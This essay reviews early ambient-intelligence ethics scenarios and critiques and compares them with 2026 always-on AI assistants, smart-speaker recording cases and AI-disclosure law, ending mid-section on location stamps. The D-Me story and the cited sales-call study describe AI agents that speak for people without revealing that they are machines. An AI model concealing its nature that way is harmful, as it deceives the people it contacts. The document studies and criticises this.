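# What early ambient intelligence ethics foresaw about always-on AI assistants

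## What ambient intelligence was, and how to judge its predictions

Ambient intelligence (AmI) was a plan for homes, clothes and streets full of small computers that would recognise people, learn their habits and act on their wishes without waiting for a command. It was named at the Dutch electronics company Philips in the late 1990s, and the European Union paid for much of the research. For about ten years, a group of ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists warned that such surroundings would harm privacy and autonomy and could easily lead to dependence and manipulation. Most of these surroundings were never built, but by 2026 there were AI assistants that run all day, remember their users and act for them, so the old warnings are worth checking. Comparing eight scenarios and proposals from that period with events up to December 2026 shows which warnings held, what became of the safeguards,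 and what both imply for the new assistants.

### From ubiquitous computing to a European research programme

The idea of ambient intelligence is older than the term. In 1988 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, coined "ubiquitous computing" for a future in which computers inside everyday objects replace the PC. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, published in 1991, he compared computers with electric motors. A factory around 1900 had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. By 1991 an ordinary car had 22 motors and 25 solenoids, and drivers had no reason to notice them. Weiser wanted computers to disappear in the same way, and the first goal was to have hundreds in each room. His laboratory was already experimenting with badges that opened doors for authorized wearers and let the telephone system forward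 calls to the room they were in. Weiser wrote that none of this needed a revolution in artificial intelligence, only computers with information about their own location.

*The AMI innovation narrative*, by Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, traces the phrase "ambient intelligence" to a presentation that Zelkha and Epstein gave at Philips in June 1998. Many accounts start in 1999 because the first publication appeared that year, in a Dutch IT journal. The new idea was that machines would anticipate what people wanted, so people would stop instructing them. Philips had a commercial interest in this because it was looking for the next direction for consumer electronics.

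The Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), which advised the European Commission on research policy, took up the vision in 1999. The next year it launched a scenario exercise, in which the Commission's institute in Seville worked with 35 experts from across Europe. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) compiled the result, and its definition of ambient intelligence became the standard one. It describes intelligent interfaces in all kinds of objects, and an environment "capable of recognising and responding to the presence of different individuals", often invisibly. Four short stories illustrate the definition. In one, a business traveller walks through immigration while a device on her wrist handles the identity checks. In another, a software "Digital Me" answers its owner's calls in the owner's voice. A Philips executive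 chaired the working group behind the stories.

On ISTAG's advice, the Commission made ambient intelligence the leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006. *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) gives the budget as 3.7 billion euros. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon describe the same sum as money for electronics, materials science and engineering in general, so it shows how far the theme reached rather than how much was spent on smart homes.

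The preface to ISTAG's 2001 scenarios describes them as futures that "can (but need not) be realised", and expressly not as extrapolations. But they were partly a forecast, since Brey notes that ISTAG expected many applications to be on the market by 2010, and partly a plan, since ISTAG used them to work out which technologies Europe should fund. It would be unfair to mark them wrong because the hotel rooms and wrist devices of 2010 looked different. It is more useful to ask what the stories assumed about who would be in control.

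### One household, two abilities

Profiling and context awareness set ambient intelligence apart from ordinary automation. Profiling means recording a person's habits and traits and using that record to predict their behaviour or adapt to them. Context awareness means sensing the current situation and changing the system's behaviour to suit it.

Brey opens with a story from Raisinghani and colleagues (2004) that illustrates both context awareness and profiling. A young mother drives home with her baby. A camera at the house recognises her, and the house switches off the alarm, unlocks the front door and turns on the lights. This is context awareness, because the system has sensed who is at the door and when. The system also uses profiling to set the lights to a brightness it has learned she likes.

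The refrigerator then composes a shopping list from its record of what the family eats and data from the kitchen cupboards on what they have used up since the last trip. It fetches prices from five supermarkets, orders from the cheapest and directs her there, where a full cart is waiting. Her only decision is to add three more items. The refrigerator needs a long record of the family, sensors, a network connection and permission to spend money, and the last three make that record more consequential. The story does not mention who else can read the record, or what happens if a supermarket pays for a place on the list.

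### The critics and the six privacy features

Several researchers examined the ethical and social consequences of ambient intelligence. Marc Langheinrich, a computer scientist, asked in 2001 whether ubiquitous computing threatened privacy in ways that other computing did not. Jürgen Bohn and colleagues (2005) looked at consequences in daily economic life, such as a car that reports its owner's driving style to the insurer. Philip Brey, a philosopher, examined the claim that people gain control over their surroundings by handing control to machines. Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas coined the term "technology paternalism" for machines that autonomously enforce their coded rules on people. Mireille Hildebrandt and Antoinette Rouvroy, both legal scholars, wrote about how profiling affects the people it describes and the law that should protect them. The European Commission, which was funding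 the ambient intelligence vision, also funded a critique of it through SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence), a project it launched in 2005. Wright, Gutwirth, Friedewald, Vildjiounite and Punie edited the project's book.

Langheinrich found four properties that made ubiquitous computing special where privacy was concerned, and Brey added two that come with ambient intelligence:

- Ubiquity: computers are everywhere, so their privacy problems reach every part of life.
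- Invisibility: people often do not know that a computer is present, or that it is collecting data about them.
- Sensing: cameras and microphones smaller than buttons could pick up high-quality sound and video, and perhaps signs of stress, fear or excitement.
- Memory amplification: systems could record everything a person does and says and make the past searchable. Brey's word for the result is a "life-log".
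- Profiling: smart objects build and use a unique record of each user's characteristics, preferences and behaviour.
- Connectedness: the objects exchange data with other devices, near and far, so personal information can travel unless someone puts a barrier in its way.

The features matter most in combination. Brey argues that if computers are everywhere, out of sight and quick to act on their own, nobody can approve each recording as it happens. Designers must therefore build the approval in beforehand, and users mostly have to trust settings that someone else chose. Langheinrich had a related worry that people hardly consent to giving up their data if their only alternative is to stay out of the building. Brey's argument is strong because it follows from the definition of the technology and doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions. But it relies heavily on the technology being invisible,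 so it is somewhat weaker for products that people knowingly switch on.

### How SWAMI built its dark scenarios

The SWAMI team answered ISTAG's cheerful stories with four unpleasant ones. *Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter of the project's book, describes how the team wrote them. The team first reviewed existing AmI projects and scenarios and found that many of their marvels had a negative side that had received little attention. It then held a workshop with outside experts on threats and vulnerabilities. In a second, internal workshop, the team agreed on rough outlines for four contrasting stories, which it then turned into scripts.

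Two checks kept the scripts realistic. In the "technology check" the team asked whether the devices in a story were probable, and in the "reality check" whether the press had already reported similar events. All the partners then reviewed all the scripts. The team analysed each story for its technologies, its driving forces, the threats to privacy, identity, trust, security and inclusion that it exposed, and the gaps it revealed in existing law. A second group of experts commented on the result.

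The reality check makes the scenarios more credible as warnings but less impressive as predictions, because some of the scripts' footnotes cite news reports. When a character mentions that police have been investigating innocent people because of bad profiling, the note cites a *Wired News* article from September 2005 about a nun and a terrorism watch list. The warning is, in effect, a prediction that something that had already happened would keep happening.

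The critique reached Emile Aarts, the Philips research leader who had promoted the vision for years. In the foreword to SWAMI's book, Aarts admitted that the field had "hardly paid attention" to trust, security and legal questions, let alone the more ethical ones. Aarts also recalled an audience member calling a lecture both ingenious and ridiculous.

### Why the vision stalled

By 2010, the year in the title of ISTAG's scenarios, researchers in the field were openly disappointed. José and colleagues, whom Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon quote at length, wrote that they would have expected enduring principles and a growing stock of solved problems by then. Instead, they saw researchers still building technology from scratch to act out the old scenarios. Anticipation and strong personalisation, which were central to the vision, were far from achieved, and people in the field increasingly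 doubted whether they were desirable.

Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon visited Philips's laboratories, where researchers had built a shop window that tracked a shopper's eyes and displayed the shoes she was looking at. But people often shop in pairs, and the window had no way to determine whose eyes to follow. Looking at something also doesn't always mean wanting it, and confusing the two could embarrass someone outside a lingerie shop. More generally, Brey had argued in 2006 that a machine would need an advanced form of AI that did not exist to guess people's wishes correctly nearly every time. In 2009 Aarts and his colleague Grotenhuis conceded that the early scenarios no longer matched how people wanted to live, partly because of the financial crisis, and proposed an "AmI 2.0" with more modest products. Their example of success was an animation and game that calmed children before a hospital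 scan.

Bell and Dourish had argued instead in 2007 that ubiquitous computing was already here, in a messier form than its planners had imagined, and that the perfectly seamless network of the scenarios was a myth. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon largely agree, and point out that an iPhone could do more or less everything ISTAG's business traveller needed, even though it didn't anticipate the user's needs.

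The two diagnoses are compatible. Connected devices arrived, but machines that act on their own guesses did not. Warnings about sensors, networks and stored records could therefore start coming true within a few years, while warnings about such machines could not come true until AI improved.

### The assistants of late 2026

That AI came with large language models, and in the autumn of 2026 companies began offering it to the public as always-on assistants. OpenAI launched Dots in September, giving each one its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on its own initiative, depending on which accounts its user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). In early December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to those who pay $20, and to Europe.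 Meta released its rival product, Muse, on 8 September, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) presents it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Both products can access emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). Alexa+, an upgrade of Amazon's voice assistant, is free for Prime members and works on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, the app and the web (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026). It is the closest of the three to the old intelligent home, because the line of Alexa devices that Amazon (2026) announced in October includes a bedside clock and a 16-inch display.

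Muse has the clearest user numbers. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about a quarter of the people who created a Muse use it daily (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). That would be roughly 2.5 million people a day. The bigger figures in circulation measure other things. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports more than one billion weekly users, but across all the company's products. Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026) counts users of Amazon's shopping assistant over a year, not users of Alexa+.

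These products partly match the six features. Memory, profiling and connectedness fit all three products well. Invisibility does not fit well for the owner, who signs up and chooses which accounts to connect, but it fits better for bystanders, the people whom someone else's device records or affects. A person who writes to a Muse user has no obvious way of knowing that software will read the message, so Brey's point about consent applies more to the sender than to the user.

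### A test for old warnings

The products differ so much from the ones the critics had in mind that comparing devices would tell us little. It is fairer to ask the same three questions about each warning. Did the critic name a mechanism, meaning which part of the system would do what, and to whom? Did that mechanism later operate in the world? What happened to the safeguard the critics proposed against it?

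"Privacy will suffer" fails the first question. Brey warned that a smart object's profile of its user may also contain the interests of a firm, so that the object recommends purchases the user does not need. That warning passes because someone could look inside a product and find that it is not true. The third question has three possible answers. A safeguard counts as adopted if law or common products now do what was proposed, as weakened if they do it only in part or with large exceptions, and as not adopted if they do not do it. Calling a proposal "ignored" also requires evidence that the people responsible knew of it and passed it over. Aarts's foreword shows that Philips knew of the SWAMI critique in general, but this is not evidence about any single proposal.

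Hindsight can make vague warnings look accurate. After twenty years and many thousands of products, a reader can find something that resembles almost any gloomy story. Requiring the mechanism to match as well as the outcome limits this problem. If an assistant's user loses money to an ordinary software fault, for example, that does not confirm a warning about divided loyalty. Some of SWAMI's warnings drew on events that had recently been in the news. Warnings like these deserve little credit, and mainly for what they said would spread or get worse.

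The question about safeguards also helps prevent the opposite mistake. If a predicted harm never happened, the critics may have been wrong, or lawmakers may have listened to them. We can tell which only from the history of the safeguard.

The test is lenient about dates. ISTAG's horizon was 2010, but a mechanism that first appeared in a product in 2026 still counts as having occurred. That seems right for ethical warnings, which were about what would happen if such machines came to exist, but it gives the critics sixteen extra years to be right. The test also doesn't correct for how the cases were chosen. People remember the warnings that turned out to matter, so a set of eight from a literature of this size will tend to favour the critics somewhat, even if each is judged strictly.

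## An agent that speaks for its owner: the Digital Me scenario of 2001

The first of the eight cases comes from enthusiasts of ambient intelligence. Of the four stories that ISTAG published in 2001, the one about a man named Dimitrios and the software that answers his calls comes closest to the assistants of 2026. Ducatel and colleagues printed a one-page version at the front of their report and a longer version, with notes in the margin, in an annex. The story is mostly cheerful, and most of the doubts are in the notes.

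The stories had a political purpose as well as a technical one. About ten years later, Burgelman recalled in *Slow food slow growth slow ICT the environmental intelligence perspective* that European policymakers had needed an independent vision that went beyond the infrastructure plans coming mainly from the United States. By April 2002, an advisory service for British applicants for EU research money was using the report as publicity. The notice in Times Higher Education (2002) told readers that one scenario "predicts what life could be like" for Dimitrios in 2010, evidently without including the report's own caveat about prediction.

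### A coffee break with the D-Me

Dimitrios is 32 and works for a large food company. At four in the afternoon he is having coffee with his boss and some colleagues, and he would rather not be disturbed. He wears a Digital Me, or D-Me, in his clothes. It learns about him from his interactions with his surroundings and acts for him by handling messages and making decisions. Dimitrios programmed part of it at the start and enjoyed having to put his identity and relationships into formal terms. He can set three levels of privacy and match them to three closed groups of people. He meant to update his initial settings from time to time but never did, and much of what the D-Me does now rests on two years of data about him.

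The D-Me answers unimportant calls in a copy of its owner's voice and accent, in whatever language the caller speaks. At ten past four his wife calls. The device compares what it has recorded of his surroundings (who is speaking, about what, and where) with what it can tell about the call, including the subject and how emotional she sounds. It then talks to her in his voice, explains what he is doing and tries to negotiate a delay. She knows he owns a D-Me, but Ducatel and colleagues leave open whether she can tell if she is talking to him or the device.

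Meanwhile, an older man in the nearby metro station has left home without his medicine, and his D-Me sends a request for help. Dimitrios has a similar condition (a heart problem, in the short version) and takes the same drug. His D-Me withholds his name because of his privacy level and does not offer his personal help because he is busy. It sends the older man's D-Me a list of nearby pharmacies, alternative drugs, a self-help group and medical contacts, and that D-Me will select what to tell its owner.

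Dimitrios's device uses his medical history to answer a stranger without involving him. Leaving out his name only partly protects him, because such a detailed answer suggests that somebody nearby takes the drug, and a second or third request could narrow down who it is.

The D-Me now decides that the wife's call is pressing. It alerts Dimitrios with a prearranged tone, and he answers on one of the cafeteria's "Displayphones", shared terminals that have made it unnecessary for many people to carry a phone. She is calling about their nine-year-old son's homework, for which he has to find out about everyday life in Egypt. Dimitrios asks the D-Me to find a child there, and ten minutes later the boy is on a video call, with live translation, to the daughter of a well-off Egyptian businessman.

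### The doubts in the margin

According to one of the notes, Dimitrios's wife hates the D-Me. She suspects him of living parallel lives, would much rather get him on the phone right away, and has quarrelled with him over the device from the start. In another note, Dimitrios tries to ignore that he lost some of his data when his provider's server crashed. The experts also imagined people wearing several D-Mes with different identities, for fun, for personal development or for crime.

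In other notes, the experts suggested that companies could give the devices away to young people and build services on individual profiling, personalised advertising and even the appeal of a Tamagotchi, the electronic pet that needed regular feeding. They compared this with mobile operators, who were virtually giving phones away to gain customers. They concluded that the D-Me would be viable only if users shared their personal information freely and providers could still profit from it, through information brokerage and automated purchasing. They did not know whether Europeans would accept this.

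The annex also has a formal list of problems:

- Privacy: who owns the data, who controls its content and who can get access to it.
- Authenticity: people with several identities, and "marketed" identities.
- Security: viruses, hackers and ordinary computer or network failures.
- Ethics: false identities, controlled environments, the effect on different generations, and a "wish-technology" that turns adults into children.
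- Crime: easier networking among criminals.
- Digital divide: unequal access, which the experts linked to the question of which business model would drive the devices' development.

The notes are better predictions than the list because they are more specific. Hackers and viruses threaten every networked device, so "security" could hardly have turned out wrong. The note about the wife describes how software comes between two people who know each other and one of them stops trusting the other. The note about free devices specifies who would pay and with what.

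ISTAG's experts did not expect machines to recognise speech and speakers reliably in everyday surroundings by 2010, because of background noise, differences between voices and the difficulty of modelling spoken language. They thought owners might have to enter the first data with a keyboard. The forecast was good, as Amazon's Echo, a speaker that could pick up a command from across a room, went on sale only in late 2014. The experts also thought it would be very difficult to automate the D-Me's decisions, since software would have to infer, negotiate and learn across many areas of life.

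### The same features in 2025 and 2026

Some phones can now imitate their owner's voice. In 2023 Samsung let Korean-speaking users record themselves so that its assistant, Bixby, could read their typed replies aloud to callers in a copy of their voice. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, translate a call as it happens and speak the translation in a voice like the speaker's. This is very close to the D-Me's multilingual answers, but in both products the owner still decides what to say.

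In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment, speaking with human-sounding hesitations. Critics objected that the person at the salon did not know she was talking to a machine, and Google promised that the system would identify itself. In 2025 Google began offering US search users an AI that calls local businesses to ask about prices and availability, and announces itself as an automated caller.

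Assistants that screen calls are more common than assistants that make them. Google's Pixel phones have been able to question callers since 2018, and in 2025 Apple added a similar iPhone feature that asks unknown callers for their name and reason before the phone rings. These tools mostly stop strangers, whereas the D-Me screened a spouse. The closest match to its judgement about the wife is an iPhone setting from 2024 that holds back notifications unless they seem to need immediate attention. Apple's example of a message that would get through was a text about picking up a child early from daycare.

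The always-on assistants go further. A Dot that emails people unprompted can deflect someone in writing, much as the D-Me did by voice, and the recipient sees a familiar name in the sender field.

Agents that deal with other people's agents are at an earlier stage. ISTAG's experts wanted an open standard that would let any provider plug in its services. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents from different companies can describe their abilities and pass tasks to each other. It is used more to connect business software than to connect the personal agents of two passengers in a metro station. Bargaining between agents already looks uneven. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025) had agents built on different language models negotiate consumer purchases with one another. Some models got markedly better deals for their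 side than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. If these results carry over to real products, ISTAG's worry about unequal access will apply to the quality of a person's agent as well as to whether they have one.

### How people react to the machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) tested the complaint of Dimitrios's wife in a commercial setting, randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80 percent when it did so before the conversation. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence was the same. Sellers therefore have a strong financial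 reason not to disclose the bot, and good manners alone probably won't get them to do it.

In text messages, too, what the software does differs from what people think of it. For *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec, DiFranzo and colleagues asked 219 pairs of people to discuss a policy question by chat, and gave suggested replies to both partners, one or neither. People whose partners used the suggestions found them more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who suspected their partners of using suggestions rated them more negatively, whether or not the suspicion was correct. The margin note describes the same suspicion in Dimitrios's wife.

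Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, tested the effect of who wrote a reply separately from the effect of who people believed wrote it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but any reply made them feel less heard if they believed it came from an AI.

These experiments support the wife's side of the story, but the participants were customers or strangers, who owed each other little. The effect may well be larger in families, because someone who expects a husband to pick up the phone has more to lose, but the experiments did not test this. They do suggest that an owner, like a seller, would be tempted to hide the use of an agent, because a delegated conversation goes best when the other person never finds out.

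### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has forbidden this kind of concealment since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

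The word "agent" does not appear in the Act. According to Conventus Law's commentary on the draft guidelines, the Commission considered adding agents through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, but decided against it. The Commission covered them in its interpretation instead. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will deal with a person, in which case they must build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

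Under the guidelines, an email from an agent could have an AI label at the top, and a phone agent could introduce itself aloud at the start of the call. A special tone, a line in the terms and conditions, or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough by itself. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. One clear notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with people who may form an emotional attachment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

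Under these rules, the D-Me would have had to tell Dimitrios's wife, in the first call of the coffee break, that she was talking to an AI acting for him. Its maker could hardly argue that this was obvious because she knew about the device. The Commission limits that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and counts a genuinely human-sounding voice as a reason for doubt.

A second rule covers the copied voice, but its protection is weaker. The guidelines treat cloned voices of real people as deep fakes if they would falsely seem authentic, and whoever uses the system must label them. But private individuals are exempt when they act in a purely personal capacity, even if they post the result on social media. Dimitrios would therefore not have to label the cloned voice for his wife, though the D-Me's maker would still have to make the device identify itself as an AI. If he let it take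 work calls in the same voice, he or his employer would probably have to label it.

It is less clear whether the duty covers the exchange with the older man's device. The guidelines exclude background traffic between machines if the output is not intended to reach a person, but they include agents that deal with people through other agents. The pharmacy list was ultimately meant for the older man, so the duty arguably applies, at least to the device that speaks to him. Where agents need to prove who they are, the Commission points to the EU's digital identity wallets, which could store verifiable evidence of an agent's identity and permissions.

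There is also a large gap for AI-assisted writing. If an AI drafts a message and a person properly reviews and sends it, the recipient is dealing with a person and so gets no notice. This seems reasonable, since otherwise nearly every email would soon need a label, but it does nothing to reduce the suspicion that Hohenstein and colleagues measured.

It is too early to judge how well the rule works. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it, but the EU's AI Office can act if the same company supplies both the underlying general-purpose model and the product, as OpenAI does with Dots, which are still new in Europe.

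### Narrower rules in the United States

American state laws mostly cover other situations. California's 2019 law, which MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes as the first on chatbot disclosure, applies only to bots that knowingly deceive someone to make a sale or influence an election. In Utah, sellers that use generative AI with consumers must disclose it if the consumer asks, and professionals regulated by the state must disclose it prominently at the start of high-risk interactions (DLA Piper, 2026). Maine enacted a Chatbot Disclosure Act in June 2025 for businesses that use chatbots, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

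Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. New York's 2025 law was the first to require safeguards for them, and it makes providers remind users at set intervals that they are not communicating with a human. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion laws by September 2026. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law, one of the nine, covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user" but not those used only for customer service or productivity, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). It would probably not cover an agent that only manages email.

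None of these laws would have helped Dimitrios's wife. He wasn't selling her anything, she wasn't a patient or client, and the companion laws protect the chatbot's user, not the people it contacts. A proposed California bill, AB 410, would come much closer to the European rule. According to MultiState, it would extend disclosure requirements to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person.

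Political campaigns push in the other direction. In September 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, was collecting comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, an advocacy group, to allow political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices, to reach cellphones without prior consent. Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices. This dispute is about consent, which comes before disclosure, because people would have no say in whether the machine calls them.

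### What ISTAG got right and wrong

ISTAG was right about delegated conversation. Software now answers, screens and writes for people using information about them, and by 2026 it could do so without new instructions each time. The match is imperfect because voice imitation, judging urgency and acting freely came in separate products, while Dimitrios's device did all three. Still, the mechanism is the same, and the experts described it about two decades before anyone could build it well.

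They were also right about the wife, which is the more impressive prediction. The story presents the D-Me as a way to expand human relationships, but according to the note it was souring Dimitrios's closest one. ISTAG proposed no remedy for the problem it called authenticity. The experts asked for an off-switch within reach of ordinary people and something like a volume control over access, both of which Dimitrios would have controlled. The European duty to disclose benefits the person on the other end of the line, so it goes beyond what ISTAG asked for and doesn't count as adopting one of its safeguards.

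The prediction about the business model was fairly accurate. Companies did build large services on free access, profiling and personalised advertising, although this doesn't settle how far assistants themselves will depend on advertisers. OpenAI's monthly charge for Dots doesn't fit the prediction that users would mainly exchange their data for services.

The scenario's largest technical mistake was to imagine devices communicating directly, with D-Mes finding each other over short-range radio and pooling parts of their owners' records. Dots run on computers in OpenAI's cloud, so the main risk for someone like Dimitrios is that one company holds his whole record, rather than that a stranger's device will work out his illness. ISTAG had left open where the data would be stored. The annex describes the choice between the device, the network and a central database as mainly a societal decision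 that affects control and security.

ISTAG also expected shared screens, such as cafeteria Displayphones, to replace the mobile phone, but phones took over the jobs of most other devices instead. The experts expected the D-Me to arrive before the technology in the story of Carmen, a commuter who shares a car, avoids traffic jams and collects groceries she ordered electronically, because her city needed so much new infrastructure. Route guidance, ride-sharing apps and online groceries were ordinary by the late 2010s, mostly without that infrastructure, while Dimitrios's agent was not feasible until large language models arrived.

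## Devices that listen and record at home and in public

Dimitrios's D-Me could judge whether his wife's call should interrupt his coffee break only because it was listening during the break, so it also recorded his boss and colleagues. Critics of ambient intelligence worried about such bystanders as much as about owners. They expected that people wouldn't notice the sensors, that records would be kept forever, that devices would record bystanders, and that consent would exist only in theory because anyone who refused would have to go without the technology. Amazon alone had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices by 2023, and camera glasses and recording pendants have followed, so these warnings and the SWAMI team's design rules can now be compared with real products.

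### The coffee cup left in the office

Langheinrich (2001), in *Privacy by Design*, imagined a coffee cup that records what is said around it. Its owner accidentally leaves it in a colleague's office and later learns that the colleague spent most of the day gossiping about her. Langheinrich thought courts would mostly refuse such recordings as evidence, but the harm would already be done. He wanted to prevent such accidents and to help people who wished to respect each other's privacy. He did not try to stop professional spies, because he thought no design could.

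In *Disappearing Computers Everywhere*, Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues described the loss of the "fleeting moment", a remark that the speaker hopes others will soon forget. If a friend wears a device that records everything, any private remark may be replayed in high-quality sound and video. They expected that just dealing with people who never forget would strain relationships, even if nobody played the recordings. They also expected the police to want the recordings. Police in Arkansas did ask Amazon for recordings from an Echo speaker after a death in 2015, and Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to hand them over.

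Rouvroy (2008), in *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence*, made the broader claim that constant observation gives people a strong incentive for "anticipative conformity", adjusting their behaviour in advance to what an observer might expect of them. This claim is much harder to check than the coffee cup example, because remarks people decide not to make leave no record.

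Langheinrich, like Brey, doubted that asking permission would solve the problem, since nobody walking down a busy street could press "OK" for hundreds of devices. He also wrote that asking for people's consent when they can avoid tracking only by staying out of a building "comes dangerously close to blackmailing". He wanted the building to switch off tracking only for the visitor who refused it, and meeting recorders to mute and blur anyone who declined. Friedewald, Vildjiounaite and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy, Identity and Security in Ambient Intelligence*, applied the argument to travel: without better protection, people would have to accept threats to their privacy or stop travelling, and those who travel for work cannot stop. In Bohn and colleagues' example of the car that reports to the insurer, drivers who opted out would pay a much higher premium, so people on low incomes would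 be least free to refuse.

### What smart speakers send

A smart speaker's microphone stays on all day, but this confirms the early predictions less clearly than it might seem. A small program on the device only compares the last moments of sound with the pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa", and keeps overwriting what it has heard. The speaker starts sending audio to the company when it finds a match. Amazon described its product this way to Newcomb (2019), in *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I*, and added that a blue ring lights up whenever an Echo is recording.

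*When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), an independent study by Dubois, Kolcun, Mandalari and colleagues, tested whether smart speakers record constantly. The researchers played 134 hours of television shows to speakers from several makers and monitored the speakers' lights and network traffic. They found no evidence of constant recording, but the speakers woke by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour, and on some devices a tenth of these false activations lasted ten seconds or more. At the highest rate, a home with four hours of talk or television a day would send about four accidental recordings a day. The same year, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues found more than 1,000 sound sequences that could wake an assistant by mistake, including "election", which could be mistaken for "Alexa".

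The warning was therefore too strong if it meant that speakers transmit everything, but it was right about accidental recordings, which led to lawsuits against Google and Apple. In the Google case, people complained that Google Assistant had recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that outside contractors received some of the recordings. A judge gave final approval to a $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). Apple agreed to pay $95 million over similar complaints about Siri and has acknowledged that contractors listened to Siri audio, according to The Record. Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the recordings were illegal.

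These cases show how little the law offers people who are overheard. The judge in the Google case had earlier let buyers of the devices sue as a class, but not users whose conversations Google had recorded by mistake. Under the settlement, Rijo reports, buyers can expect about $18 to $56 each and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) reports that the Siri settlement covers current and former owners and purchasers of Siri devices, with up to $20 per device for at most five devices. A dinner guest who was recorded but never owned such a device gets nothing. By Fortune's count (2025), Apple made $705 billion in profit over the period in question, so the settlement equaled little more than a hundredth of one percent of its profit.

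### Keeping features instead of recordings

The SWAMI team's general principle in *Safeguards* (2010), a chapter of the project's book, was data minimisation, which means collecting, sending and keeping no more personal data than the task needs. The team admitted that it is hard to say what a task needs, and recommended choosing the less intrusive technology even if it made the data less accurate.

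Under the first specific rule, devices should log a few pre-selected features of a signal, such as the frequency and amplitude of a vibration, rather than the raw signal. Amazon did the opposite with Alexa. In April 2019 Bloomberg revealed that thousands of people listened to and transcribed customers' recordings to improve the software. They worked in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* Amazon told Newcomb that it used an extremely small number of interactions, that reviewers could not identify the customers, and that people could delete recordings and opt out. Richard Ford, a security expert, told Newcomb that the company wanted raw sound because the best training data has background noise, barking dogs and people changing their minds. SWAMI's team would have accepted a worse speech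 recogniser to avoid storing raw recordings.

Four years later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even then, the FTC alleged, Amazon left transcripts of what the children had said in some of its databases. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and to stop building or improving products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

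The leftover transcripts expose a weakness in the rule. A few numbers about a vibration reveal much less than the vibration, but a transcript contains nearly everything that matters in a conversation and is easier to search and copy than the sound. Apple stopped keeping Siri audio by default in 2019, after its own scandal over human reviewers, and *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) repeats that it keeps recordings only from users who opt in. It still keeps transcripts of requests, which Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says are linked to a random identifier and not to the user's account. Bee, a recording wristband whose maker Amazon bought in 2025, discards the sound and keeps text and summaries. Both companies follow the rule to the letter, but I would call it weakened, mainly because the content it was meant to protect is now kept as text.

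### Blurring time and place

SWAMI's team also wanted devices to use averaged or relative time and location stamps instead of exact ones, because anyone who holds two sets of records can match them by their exact time stamps. For example, a log of somebody opening the fridge at 03:12 could be combined with a log of a phone call at 03:13 to reconstruct part of that night's events.

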